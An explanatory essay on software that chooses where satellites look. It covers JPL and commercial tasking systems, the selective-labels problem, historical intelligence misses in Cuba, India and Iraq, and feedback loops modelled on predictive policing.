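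For example, suppose the software divides the scene into seven columns, whose cloud cover from left to right is 90%, 80%, 30%, 10%, 20%, 70% and 90%. The final photograph is three columns wide. The five possible windows have average cloud cover of 67%, 40%, 20%, 33% and 60%, so the satellite photographs the third, fourth and fifth columns. It would choose the same columns even if a wildfire were burning in the sixth, because this version of the software scores only cloud cover. JPL says the satellite can also cancel the photograph if the scene ahead is cloudy, saving storage for another target.

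The flights show that a small satellite can look, choose and point within a single pass, and JPL describes cloud avoidance as "now proven". But neither JPL's article nor the engineers' slides compare the number of usable photographs with and without the software, so the size of the benefit is unknown. At a tilt of 50 degrees, the camera's colour bands no longer lined up, and the engineers had to switch to a cloud detector that uses only one band.

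JPL planned later tests to look for storms, and then for fires and volcanic eruptions. These would come closer to tipping and cueing because the software would choose what to look at instead of what to avoid. *Real-Time Instrument Planning and Perception for Novel Measurements of Dynamic Phenomena* (2025), a paper on volcanic plumes, identifies cloud avoidance as the use engineers had demonstrated in orbit by July 2025. It also says that many spacecraft are unsuited to the technique because highly agile sensors are rare.

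JPL's engineers made the important choices in advance when they set the goal, trained the cloud detector and calculated the permitted angles. Once the sequence starts, people on the ground hardly have time to see the first photograph and object, so in practice human control means deciding whether to start it.

### CASTT and the missing ship

CASTT, a software platform from the US company Auria, selects targets over hours or days and buys the images from commercial satellite operators. In *Closed-Loop Satellite Planning and Scheduling for Low-Latency Data Collection*, Dhingra, Kearns and colleagues (2025), who all work for Auria, describe the platform and demonstrate it on a ship.

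A user configures a mission, such as watching a port for a particular ship. The software compares what seven satellite operators can offer, weighing the expected value of the information against the cost, and orders an image. Another company's program detects the vessels in it. CASTT then compares the result with a pattern it has learned from earlier images. If the ship is where it should be, the software orders the next image at the normal interval. If not, it orders an image of another place where the ship is likely to be.

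When the ship was missing in the demonstration, the software ordered an image of a second location. Setting up the mission was the only manual step. Dhingra and colleagues used real satellite images but concealed the places and dates, and they did not report whether the ship was found at the second location. The demonstration therefore shows that the chain of orders works, but not that the software chose well.

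The software also had little freedom to choose where to look, because someone had identified the alternative location before the search began. It was not scanning the whole coast for likely hiding places. Dhingra and colleagues describe a more flexible method that scores possible looks by how much they should reduce uncertainty, as in the last column of the port table. For now, the follow-up depends on a simpler test of whether the ship is where the pattern predicts.

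CASTT's autonomy is adjustable, so analysts can be in the loop, approving its choices, or on the loop, supervising them. One argument for leaving analysts out is speed. The engineers measured the process at less than five seconds, excluding the collection itself. In a simulation based on the orbits of the seven operators' satellites, the median time from request to delivered data was 85 minutes, compared with 141 minutes for the best single operator.

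Real ordering was far slower. Dhingra and colleagues queried one operator every hour for two weeks about three targets, and recorded how late they could still order each available image. The shortest notice was about seven hours, and the median was between 32 and 48 hours, depending on the target. Imaging a moving ship through this operator therefore depends heavily on a good forecast of where the ship will be. With notice periods that long, a ten-minute check by an analyst would rarely make the image late. The case for skipping the check is stronger where the satellite has to react within one pass, or where there are too many orders for staff to check.

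### BlackSky and the news

BlackSky, one of the NRO's imagery suppliers, has claimed much wider autonomy for its software. In the 2023 interviews by Aerospace America, its executive said "tasking is automated". The company's AI read news from around the world, including local foreign-language sources, identified emerging events and tasked the satellites to photograph them. During the fall of Afghanistan, for instance, the system would order an image when a city or an air base was captured. The executive said it had collected hundreds of images from hundreds of such tips.

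If the claim is accurate, the company set a general goal of capturing newsworthy events, and software alone chose the specific places. That would be a case of automated selection during a war. But the only evidence is the word of a company that sells the service. The executive did not say how many of the images were useful, how many reports were false, or whether an employee could stop an order.

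It is also unclear whether BlackSky still works like this. In April 2024 it was offering customers a feed of detected world events, which is a source of tips but need not trigger any images. More recently, it has promoted a service in which customers choose a priority level and have "transparency and control" over their tasks. On another page, it invites customers to task the satellites "in just a few clicks". In these descriptions, customers pick the places and software does the rest.

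BlackSky's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) is more ambiguous. It says the constellation delivers images and analysis "autonomously (without requiring a human in the loop)" and mentions autonomous tasking among the functions of the company's software. This could describe a system that reads the news and picks its own targets, or one that takes a customer's order and handles it without further help. The report describes tip-and-cue between the company's current satellites and a new wide-area type, called AROS, as a future capability.

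### Comparing the systems

The table runs from software that only schedules to software that its makers want to select targets very widely.

| System | Who sets the goal | Who picks the target | Who can stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capella's scheduler | Customer | Customer; software picks the satellite | Not described | Trade-press account of a commercial service |
| NRO fleet, 2025–26 | Military commands and other users | Software helps with scheduling; its part in selection is unclear | Not public | Officials' speeches |
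| Dynamic Targeting | JPL engineers | Software, within the scene ahead | In practice, nobody once the sequence starts | Flight tests reported by the developers |
| CASTT | User | Software, from likely places identified in advance | Analysts, if the user keeps them in or on the loop | One demonstration by the developers |
| BlackSky, 2023 | Apparently the company | Software, from news reports | Not described | An executive's statement |
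| Sentient | Analysts | Software, as a research aim | Not public | Partly blacked-out NRO papers |

Several of the open examples come from outside the United States or depend on foreign companies. CogniSAT-6 is British and Irish, the tip-and-cue prototype by Weissman and colleagues is Israeli, and four of the seven operators that CASTT can order from are not American. Chien and colleagues list an earlier case of cloud avoidance on GOSAT-2, a Japanese satellite that measures greenhouse gases. JPL's claim to be first therefore applies only to avoiding clouds with AI on board.

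Military practice abroad is harder to assess. Scolese said that Russia was using AI across its intelligence and military operations and that China had committed billions to leading the field. He had an interest in stressing the competition, and he gave no example of either country using software to choose where to point a satellite.

Where developers have published both a method and a trial, the software had little room to choose. It picked a strip within one scene, or a port that someone had already thought of. The claims of wider choice, covering the world's news or an adversary's next move, come with no published results. Wide selection may still be rare, or the organisations doing it may keep their results secret. The second explanation is plausible because the NRO has enough satellites and motive, but its speeches and papers do not show which is correct.

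## What the unchosen places would have shown

Suppose a satellite can photograph either a port or an airfield on one pass, and the scheduling software picks the port. A photograph of the airfield might have shown six transport aircraft or bare concrete, but nobody can look it up because the image does not exist. An unseen counterfactual is what a sensor would have shown if it had pointed somewhere else. Without that information, an auditor can say whether the port was worth photographing, but not whether the airfield would have been a better choice.

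### Results that only a look reveals

Statisticians give every place a number, Y, which is 1 if a look would show activity and 0 if it would not. Another number, D, records the decision and is 1 if a satellite looks at the place and 0 if none does. Y has a value even where no satellite looks, but analysts learn it only where D is 1.

Y describes what the image would show, so a port with a ship hidden under a roof has a Y of 0. Y is also specific to a sensor and a time, so the airfield might have a Y of 0 at 10:40 in the morning and 1 at midnight.

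Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the known outcome of a case. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate it with bail in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court finds out whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases them. Judges do not release people at random, so the cases with known outcomes are a poor guide to the rest.

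D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes helping a small-loans company test whether software could improve on its loan officers. Repayment records showed who was right when the software would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but there were no such records for loans that an officer refused and the software would have approved.

With satellites, the model under test may determine which results anyone sees. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes this arrangement in lending, hiring and similar decisions, where a model scores each case and the decision-maker observes the outcome only if the score reaches a threshold. A satellite scheduler works in much the same way, imaging a port only if the model scores it highly enough. The unseen ports are then the ones the model rated low, which are the ones needed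 to check whether its low ratings were correct.

### Hit rate and share found

Suppose a model scores 1,000 sites, a satellite photographs the 100 with the highest scores, and 40 of them show activity. The hit rate is 40%. The share found, which statisticians call recall, is the proportion of all active sites that the looks discovered, and it depends on the 900 sites without photographs:

share found = 40 ÷ (40 + 900 × r)

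Here r is the proportion of those 900 sites that were active. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Active among the 900 | All active sites | Share found | Finds expected from 100 random looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 100% | 4 |
| 1% | 49 | 82% | 5 |
| 10% | 130 | 31% | 13 |
| 40% | 400 | 10% | 40 |

The hit rate is 40% in every row. The model does about eight times as well as chance in the 1% row, where it finds most of what is there, but no better than chance in the bottom row.

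If analysts know nothing about the 900 sites, r could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the share found anything from 100% down to about 4%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) deals with a similar problem for the average of the worst outcomes, and calculates both ends of the possible range instead of a single figure. Analysts can narrow the range by assuming that the model is no worse than chance, in which case r cannot exceed 40% and the share found is at least 10%. But this assumption does not come from the images, so a report that relies on it should say so.

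A model can find a low share of the active sites even if it chose well. In the 10% row there are 130 active sites and only 100 looks, so even a perfect model would find at most 77% of them. More satellites would remedy that part of the shortfall.

A manager can also raise the hit rate while finding fewer active sites. Suppose the satellite photographs only the 20 sites with the highest scores, and 18 are active. The hit rate rises to 90%, but if there are 49 active sites in all, the share found drops from 82% to 37%.

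The same gap in the data makes it hard to tell whether a new model is better than the old one. Suppose the new model also picks 100 of the 1,000 sites, and the satellite has already photographed 70 of them, 30 of which are active. The new model would lose 10 of the old model's 40 finds. Its other 30 picks have no photographs, so they could add anywhere from 0 to 30 finds. Its total is therefore between 30 and 60, a range that includes the old model's 40. D'Amour explains that, in general, the width of this range is proportional to the share of cases that the new system would accept and the old one turned down. The more a new model looks in new places, the harder it is to evaluate from old images.

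Testing a model only on the photographed sites does not solve this. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on software for detecting heart emergencies, cites earlier medical work on the same shortcut. Doctors test the patients they are worried about, so judging a model on those patients alone can give a badly biased estimate of how well it would do on all patients.

### Misses at a place that satellites were watching

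Analysts can also miss activity at a site that satellites photograph regularly. On 11 May 1998 India carried out nuclear tests at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, and surprised the US government. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best, 1998), a report for the US Congress, says that intelligence agencies had been examining activity at Pokhran on a "regular, but not constant, basis".

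The satellites may have photographed the sites at the wrong hour. Clark (2021) writes in *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* that Indian crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking spots by dawn. A photograph taken in the morning would have shown a quiet test range. Clark's article relies heavily on press reports, so the details are uncertain, but the problem is general. In the 1,000-site example, 60 of the photographed sites looked quiet. If 10 of those were active only at night, and 1% of the 900 unphotographed sites were active too, the share of active sites found is 68% instead of 82%.

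At least one useful photograph seems to have sat unexamined after it arrived. Time magazine, in a passage reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998), reported that satellite photographs taken six hours before the explosions showed clear evidence of the preparations. The agency that received them was processing its images of India on a routine schedule. Another satellite would not have helped here. An extra analyst might have found the evidence sooner, but six hours would have left very little time to act.

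Officials had known about this weakness for decades. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, had also come as a surprise. *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), a collection of declassified documents published by the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, includes a January 1975 memo on the lessons of that and other failures. One recommendation was to make sure that interpreters examined the images analysts had asked for.

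A correct warning can also look like a mistake. In late 1995 US agencies detected signs of test preparations at Pokhran, although the satellite photographs were "as clear as mud", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2013). American diplomats protested, and India did not test. Best writes that many observers credit the protest. A program that scored forecasts against events would record a predicted test that never happened, and might lower the site's score. More photographs could not settle whether lowering it was right, because they could not show what India would have done if the United States had not protested.

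The 1995 warning probably also changed what later photographs showed. Clark says that the US ambassador showed some of the satellite images to Indian officials, who learned from them which signs to hide. As D'Amour explains, the usual methods for selective labels assume that the outcome of each case depends only on the decision about that case. That assumption fails when a site's occupants learn from earlier surveillance, because the outcome there also depends on earlier decisions.

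### Western Cuba in 1962

In the autumn of 1962, the US government failed to look at western Cuba while the Soviet Union was moving nuclear missiles there. Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, an article in the CIA's own journal, uses declassified documents and interviews to reconstruct the decisions, which involved no software.

That spring the CIA had begun flying a U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over Cuba about twice a month. Each flight crossed the whole island and came back. A picture from the 29 August flight, in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery*, shows no construction at San Cristóbal, west of Havana. The flight also found anti-aircraft missiles of the type that had shot down a U-2 over the Soviet Union in 1960.

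Officials now worried about losing another plane. One U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and another, flown by a pilot based in Taiwan, disappeared over mainland China on 9 September. The next day, senior officials met in the office of McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, argued that photographs from flights outside Cuban airspace might be enough. The planners answered that such flights would probably miss the interior. The officials nevertheless replaced the next full crossing of Cuba with four flights, two offshore and two passing briefly over parts of the center and east of the island.

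Bad weather then delayed the flights. The CIA cancelled a flight if forecasters expected more than 25% cloud cover, and President Kennedy wanted the approved flights finished before he considered new ones. The last of the four took place on 7 October. Recognisable missile equipment had reached the San Cristóbal area on 17 or 18 September.

A forecast helped to keep the gap open. On 19 September the intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba, and that if it did, it would wait until the anti-aircraft defences were complete. The restrictions had come nine days earlier, mainly out of fear of an international incident, but the estimate made them harder to reverse. The day after the estimate, the CIA's acting director, Marshall Carter, asked for the decision to be reconsidered, and Rusk dismissed the request. Holland thinks the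 wrong forecast mattered less than the failure to collect photographs that could have corrected it.

On 26 September, one of the restricted flights photographed a cruise missile launch area at Banes, in eastern Cuba, according to the National Security Archive. A count of finds per flight might have looked respectable even though nobody was photographing the western end of the island. Officials cited pictures from these flights to rebut critics in Congress, and newspaper columnists described the surveillance as "elaborate" or "total".

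In early October, Arthur Lundahl, who ran the centre that interpreted the photographs, had his staff map which parts of Cuba the flights had covered. The map showed that large areas had not been photographed since late August. Lundahl recalled that John McCone, the CIA's director, "nearly came out of his chair when he saw the map". McCone had suspected since August that missiles were coming, but had been away on his honeymoon for most of September.

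On 4 October McCone told a White House committee that the CIA could not say whether the Soviet Union was building an offensive force in western Cuba. The committee then argued about whether anyone had restricted the flights. CIA planners had stopped proposing routes after hearing that officials would reject them, though there was no written ban. As a result, the president could claim to have approved every request. An auditor who checked only the requests and approvals would have found nothing wrong.

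People on the ground supplied the tip that directed the next flight. A Cuban agent had reported secret work near San Cristóbal on 7 September, and two refugees described large missiles heading west from Havana. CIA officers marked the area on a map and asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to press for a flight, fearing that officials would discount a request from the CIA alone. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Redux* (2013), McCone wanted sweeping coverage of the island but got one curtailed flight over the west. On 14 October that flight took 928 photographs in six minutes, over ground that no U-2 had photographed for 45 days. Analysts found the missiles the next day.

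Historians can partly work out what earlier photographs would have shown because the missiles were found later. For almost four weeks before 14 October, a clear photograph of San Cristóbal could have shown the equipment. It is less certain that the old schedule would have produced one, since cloud might have stopped those flights too. Historians disagree about how much the delay mattered. Holland cites Raymond Garthoff, a scholar of the crisis, who argued that finding the missiles a week or two earlier would have changed nothing. Holland replies that another week to ten days of delay could have been dangerous, because by then analysts would have judged some of the missiles ready to launch.

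### How software gaps differ from human ones

An obvious objection to worrying about software is that people have always left gaps, so software only needs to do better than people. The Cuban and Indian cases both support this objection. Before India's 1974 test, policymakers had given the Indian programme low priority and there was "no sense of urgency", according to an official review described in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974*. The archive calls the official explanations for the failures of 1974 and 1998 "strikingly similar", which does not suggest that people choosing where to look reliably learn from their misses.

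The objection sets the right standard, but these cases do not show whether software meets it. We know about them because a bomb shook the ground or a later flight found the missiles. A smuggler's airstrip that opened and closed unnoticed would not be in the historical record. The famous failures therefore show that people miss things, but we do not know what share they miss, or what share software misses.

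A trial could compare the two without knowing that share. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing people who decide alone with people who see a machine's advice. Suppose a headquarters tosses a coin each morning to decide whether its collection managers will see the software's ranking that day. Over many days, the two groups should have about the same number of active sites per day on average. If the managers find 40 active sites a day without the software and 46 with it, they miss six fewer a day with it, whether the true daily total is 49 or 130. The comparison is less reliable if one day's looks affect the next day's results, for example if a crew notices the attention and moves.

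Even if software misses less on average, it can make the same mistake in more places at once. Suppose five headquarters choose their own targets, and each independently has a 30% chance of looking at an unusual site. The chance that none of them looks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If all five use the same model, and it has a 30% chance of picking the site, then either all of them look or none does, so the chance that none looks rises to 70%. Adding sensors doesn't help much if the same scores direct both the radar and camera satellites.

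Shared software also removes a way of discovering mistakes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the differences between people who judge similar cases, because one person may reveal an outcome that another would have left unseen. A manager who likes to check fishing harbours will produce images that show what a colleague missed by neglecting them. If both managers follow the same ranking and it leaves out the harbours, neither takes those images.

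This advantage of human choosers is easy to exaggerate, because people who share a doctrine and read the same estimates do not choose independently. In 1962 almost every senior official and analyst accepted that the anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba were there simply to defend the island. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) examines cases where human experts all make the same choice. A model trained only on the outcomes those choices reveal has to extrapolate to the outcomes it never saw, and may get them wrong. Software trained on past tasking could therefore inherit a gap that every human manager shared. Designers could also deliberately run several different models, but they would have to accept that some looks go to places the best-rated model ranks low.

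*Intelligence After Next*, a short piece from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, argues that AI is good at finding more examples of what analysts already know but poor at finding things nobody thought to look for. It gives no measurements. The argument is plausible for a detector trained on pictures of known missile sites and weaker for software that flags any departure from a normal pattern.

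Software's choices can also be harder to explain than people's. Holland could interview participants and read their memos, and although they disagreed about who had restricted the flights, their reasons are fairly clear. A neural network may give a harbour a score of 0.02 without a reason that an analyst can check. But the analyst can still see where the satellites have not looked without understanding the network. A scheduler already handles the place and time of every planned look, so it could produce a map like Lundahl's every morning.

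Software can also repeat a past decision exactly if its operators kept the data, model version and settings, but nobody can rerun the meeting in Bundy's office with a different estimate. D'Amour makes the general point that testers can apply an AI system to cases people have already decided, but cannot find out what a person would have decided in the same case under other conditions. A human choice may also depend on things nobody wrote down, such as a phone call from an embassy. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this as a further difficulty in comparing algorithms with human decision-makers.

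An auditor could replay the four-port schedule with a lower importance for port D and see that the satellite would have photographed port B instead. But if no satellite photographed B that day, the auditor still wouldn't know whether a ship was there.

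## How selective looking distorts what is learned

Selective looking leaves gaps in what analysts know about places that satellites don't photograph, and it can also distort what they conclude from the images they do have. Sightings may rise because satellites are looking more often. And if software uses past sightings to decide where to look next, a small early difference in sightings between two places can grow into a large one, even if the places are equally busy.

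### Tanker trucks in Iraq

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of them. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991, and found no credible sign of later production. A presidential commission traced the causes of the mistake in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction.

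The judgment about production relied mainly on satellite images of trucks moving material to and from ammunition depots. Some were distinctive "Samarra-type" tankers, which had regularly accompanied Iraqi chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the Gulf War. Analysts took the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons. From the scale of the traffic they inferred that the army already had the weapons, and therefore that Iraq must have restarted production within the past year. Both conclusions depended on their reading of the tankers, which was wrong. The Commission points out that analysts should have considered that the tankers were there to supply water or put out fires.

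The apparent growth in traffic was misleading too. Until 2000, US imagery of Iraq had mainly supported military operations in the no-fly zones. In 2001 and 2002, collection against suspected weapons programmes more than doubled, after recommendations to give them more attention. In March 2002, the United States began "expanded imagery collection" over Baghdad and suspected weapons sites. That month, analysts began to see what they took for an increase in shipments. Some did not fully understand how much collection had changed.

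The Al Musayyib barracks was one of the most important sites in their argument. Satellites had not photographed it regularly before March 2002, because nobody had linked it to chemical or biological weapons. Analysts therefore had no baseline of normal traffic to compare with the new images, and could not tell whether tankers had been visiting for years. After the war, NGA re-examined the images using site inspections and interviews with former commanders, and concluded that the images showed "conventional maintenance and logistical activity".

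The Commission wrote that the apparent increase in truck activity "may have been due, at least in part," to the greater volume of imagery. Elsewhere it went further, saying it was only a slight oversimplification that the Iraqis were not using the trucks more often and the United States was just taking more pictures. The cautious version fits the evidence better, since nobody can now count the trucks that visited Al Musayyib before satellite coverage increased. The Commission considered the change in collection a secondary cause of the analysts' error, after their excessive reliance on the tankers as a sign of chemical weapons.

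People, not an AI system, decided to expand the imaging, and the Commission blamed poor communication between the analysts and the people who managed collection. But the same misunderstanding could arise more often with automated tasking. A scheduler can change the pattern of imaging every day, much more often than policy decisions do, and an analyst who receives only the images may not notice.

### Counting sightings per look

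The basic remedy is to divide the number of sightings by the number of looks. Suppose satellites photographed a depot 20 times last year and 4 of the images showed tankers. This year they photographed it 50 times and 10 images showed tankers. There were 2.5 times as many sightings this year, but the rate was 20% in both years.

To calculate this, analysts need to know how many images showed no truck. They should also leave out images spoiled by cloud, because those could not have shown a truck even if one was there.

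The comparison has to cover the same sites in both periods. Suppose the satellites also began photographing a barracks this year:

| Site | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | 4 of 20 looks (20%) | 10 of 50 looks (20%) |
| Barracks | No looks | 12 of 30 looks (40%) |
| Both together | 4 of 20 looks (20%) | 22 of 80 looks (27.5%) |

The combined rate rises even though traffic at the depot has not changed and nobody knows what the barracks was like last year. The Commission made the same distinction. Analysts could attribute an increase to Iraq at sites that satellites had photographed regularly before March 2002, but not at sites where regular imaging had just begun.

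Counting active sites instead of sightings has the same problem. If a site is active on 10% of days, five looks on different days have a 41% chance of catching activity at least once, and 20 looks have an 88% chance. A map of every site where analysts have ever seen activity will therefore show more sites as the satellites take more images.

Even at a single site, the rate can mislead if it combines routine photographs with those prompted by tips. The tipped photographs are more likely to show a truck, so the rate may rise simply because they make up a larger share of the total. Two photographs taken an hour apart may also show the same parked truck. Analysts can allow for both problems if the scheduler records when and why it ordered each photograph. But these corrections would not have shown that the Iraqi tankers had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

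US officials acknowledge a similar bias in reports of unidentified objects in the sky, many of which come from around military sites. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in its 2022 annual report that this "may result from a collection bias". Restricted airspace has many aircraft and sensors, and crews there have instructions to report anything odd. The *FY23 Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* (2023), from AARO, the government office that investigates such sightings, covers 291 reports and says that sightings by commercial pilots have reduced the bias. AARO's *FY2025 Consolidated Annual Report on UAP* still finds that more reports tend to come from places with more US military sensors. Some of the objects could also be foreign drones that do gather near bases. Counting reports per hour of sensor coverage would help separate the two explanations.

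### When a model learns from its own looks

Suppose two harbours, North and South, are each active on 30% of days. Past images have produced three sightings at North and two at South, and the satellite looks once a day at whichever harbour has more recorded sightings. North starts ahead and its total cannot fall, so it gets every look. After 100 days, the expected totals are 33 sightings at North and 2 at South.

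This is a feedback loop, in which a model's choices determine the data it uses to make its next choices. Even if every image of North is accurate, an analyst who compares the totals will think North is more than 16 times as busy as South.

Dividing sightings by the number of looks helps, but it does not remove this loop. Suppose the early sightings came from ten looks at each harbour, giving rates of 30% for North and 20% for South. A scheduler that always picks the harbour with the higher rate also starts with North. A run of empty images could pull North's rate below 20% and send the satellite to South, but the chance of that ever happening is only about one in four. Otherwise the satellite never returns to South, and the estimate for South stays at 20%, based on ten old looks.

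The loop does not reduce the number of finds here, because a look at either harbour has the same 30% chance of success. But it does harm when people use the record for something else. A commander who divided patrol boats between the harbours by these totals, for example, would send nearly all of them to North. The satellite would also keep photographing North even if South became active on 80% of days.

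### The evidence from predictive policing

Researchers have studied these loops most closely in software that directs police patrols. One such program, PredPol, uses a model developed for earthquake aftershocks, in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the forecast for its area. Police then patrol the areas with the highest forecasts, and the crimes they discover there become new data.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed a simple version with one officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in the first neighbourhood and a black ball for each one in the second. Every day goes like this:

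1. Draw a ball at random, and send the officer to the neighbourhood of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

This rule is less extreme than always choosing the leader, because the neighbourhood with fewer recorded crimes still gets some visits. But if the two crime rates are equal, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at 50%, and the probabilities of the possible values depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. For the two harbours, starting with three balls for North and two for South, North's final share of the looks would average 60%. There is an 18% chance that North ends up with more than 80% of the looks and a 31% chance that South ends up with the majority, though no difference between the harbours causes either outcome.

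If the crime rates differ at all, the share of visits to the neighbourhood with more crime tends to 100% in the very long run. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%. With rates that close, the urn has to grow more than a thousandfold for the odds in favour of the neighbourhood with more crime to double. Over a satellite's working life, luck in the early looks could easily matter more than the small real difference.

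The result also depends on the researchers' goal, which was to divide patrols in proportion to crime. A commander who wants only to find as much as possible should always search the busier place, provided the estimates are right. The loop is a problem because it can prevent anyone from discovering that the estimates are wrong.

Patrols can concentrate in one area much faster when the difference between areas is larger and old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with data from Oakland, California, in which old records gradually disappeared. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents to the one with the second most. Estimates of actual drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days its share was approaching 100%. When they simulated PredPol itself for a year, its forecasts varied wildly from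 run to run and did not settle at the right proportion.

Their remedy is to discount discoveries from places that get many visits. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the program discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those they discover in the second. Suppose a satellite looks at North harbour 90 times and South harbour 10 times. It should find activity 27 times at North and 3 times at South. Keeping a tenth of the first number and nine-tenths of the second leaves 2.7 for each, which correctly shows that the harbours are equally busy.

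In the Oakland simulations, this correction brought the forecasts close to the right proportion, though PredPol's remained noisy. The harbour example shows one source of noise, since one extra sighting at South would raise its corrected count by a third. The method also needs some looks at every place, because a scheduler that always picks the leader collects no data from South to correct.

Simpler software can produce loops too. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) used crime records from Baltimore to compare PredPol with "hot spots" policing, which sends officers where past crimes were densest. They ran each method for 300 simulated days in eight settings. The researchers could calculate the share of crimes found because the simulation contained every recorded crime, including those the simulated officers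 missed. PredPol had the highest average share in seven of the eight settings, but on the last day a simple density map of a year's crimes did best in six.

Both kinds of policing developed biases through feedback. Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol was fairer over the simulated period but that its bias grew faster. However, one of their measures changed fastest in most settings when patrols followed a map of the past month's crimes. In some settings the extra patrols went to mainly white neighbourhoods, unlike in earlier studies of other cities. It may therefore be hard to predict which places a feedback loop will favour without testing it on local data.

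Their review also describes an experiment by Chapman and colleagues that began with crimes scattered at random across a map. After 48 days of simulated PredPol patrols, clear hot spots had formed. When the researchers removed the feedback, no hot spots appeared. Semsar and colleagues point out that the cause may have been the shortage of officers rather than PredPol's formula, since only the ten top-ranked areas received patrols. Satellites are similarly scarce.

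There is less evidence from real patrols. A randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Semsar and colleagues also discuss, compared days when human analysts chose the patrol areas with days when an algorithm did. The researchers found no significant racial difference in arrests, but they did not examine how patrols became concentrated with long-term use.

None of these studies measured a feedback loop in satellite tasking. In the urn model, police keep no record of visits that discover nothing, whereas a satellite operator can record every empty image and calculate how often a look finds something. That prevents the crudest version of the loop, in which a place seems busier simply because it gets more visits, but it doesn't correct old estimates for places that no longer get any looks.

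### From what analysts read to what satellites collect

A loop can also run through people's beliefs. Stray (2023), in *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You*, considers software that selects reports for intelligence analysts based on what they have clicked on or rated highly. An analyst who reads a few reports about North harbour receives more of them. She comes to see North as important and requests more images of it, which lead to further reports about it. Stray argues that this loop through collection is slower than the one between the analyst and the software, but perhaps more consequential, because it changes what information exists.

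Stray borrows a comparison from Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst who wrote about the intelligence work that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pillar describes the world as a field of rocks, any of which may hide a threat, and says agencies cannot turn over all of them. If policymakers keep asking about the same few rocks, the agencies report heavily on those, and the volume of reports makes whatever is under them seem a bigger part of the problem than it is. Pillar blamed political pressure, but Stray argues that anything that biases the choice of rocks, including software, can have the same effect.

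His argument is plausible, but he did not measure the effect in an intelligence agency. The studies he cites are mostly about social media and simulated users, and he acknowledges that it is hard to tell how much recommendation software changes people's preferences in practice. If a scheduler learns directly from its own images, a loop could form without changing anyone's mind.

Stray mainly recommends that people regularly rate samples of the software's output, using the standards agencies already apply to finished reports. This could reveal that the software is recommending weak or repetitive material. But if no satellite has photographed South, raters have no report about it to assess. His paper's more useful advice for that problem comes from Richards Heuer's CIA handbook on analysis, in which Heuer tells analysts to look for evidence that would disprove their hypotheses. If the model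 rates South as quiet, photographing South tests the model better than photographing North again.

### What weakens a loop

Feedback loops weaken when information about a place arrives whether or not the model selected that place for observation. For police, this includes residents' reports of crime. For satellites, it could include transponder signals, coastguard tips or reports from people on the ground.

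The urn model gives a rough estimate of how much such tips help. Suppose North is active on 30% of days and South on 20%, so dividing looks in proportion to activity would give North 60%. The table shows North's eventual share, using the formula by Ensign and colleagues and assuming that tips arrive from each harbour in proportion to its real activity.

| Weight given to independent tips | North's eventual share of looks |
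|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 60% |

A modest weight on tips therefore prevents a complete takeover, but the bias disappears only when the scheduler ignores its own discoveries.

Tips can also be biased themselves. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which victims in some districts reported fewer of the crimes they suffered. The software predicted fewer hot spots in those districts whatever the actual crime rate. If people near South passed on only half as many tips as they should, North's share in the 50% row would rise from 65% to 79%. A scheduler that relied only on tips would still give North 75%. Transponder signals from ships would be similarly biased against places where small boats carry no transponder.

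Regular wide-area coverage is more reliable because it does not depend on anyone deciding to report. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes the journalist Caroline Haskins on why PredPol's mathematics works better for earthquakes than for crime. With earthquakes, she says, "you have seismographs everywhere". By contrast, crimes that police discover enter the data only where police are.

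Planet's daily images of the Earth come closest to a network of seismographs for activity that is visible at their level of detail. If both harbours appear in them every day, South's record keeps growing even if the scheduler always points the sharper camera at North. The daily images may still miss small boats, and cloud hides some places more often than others. The loop also continues unless the scheduler uses the daily images when it updates its estimates.

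### Exploration and exploitation

A scheduler can also weaken a feedback loop by sometimes pointing a satellite where it seems unlikely to find much. Accepting a look that seems worse in order to learn something is called exploration. It trades off against exploitation, which means choosing the look that seems best on current information. Researchers study this trade-off with "bandit" problems, named after slot machines, in which a player chooses between machines with unknown payouts.

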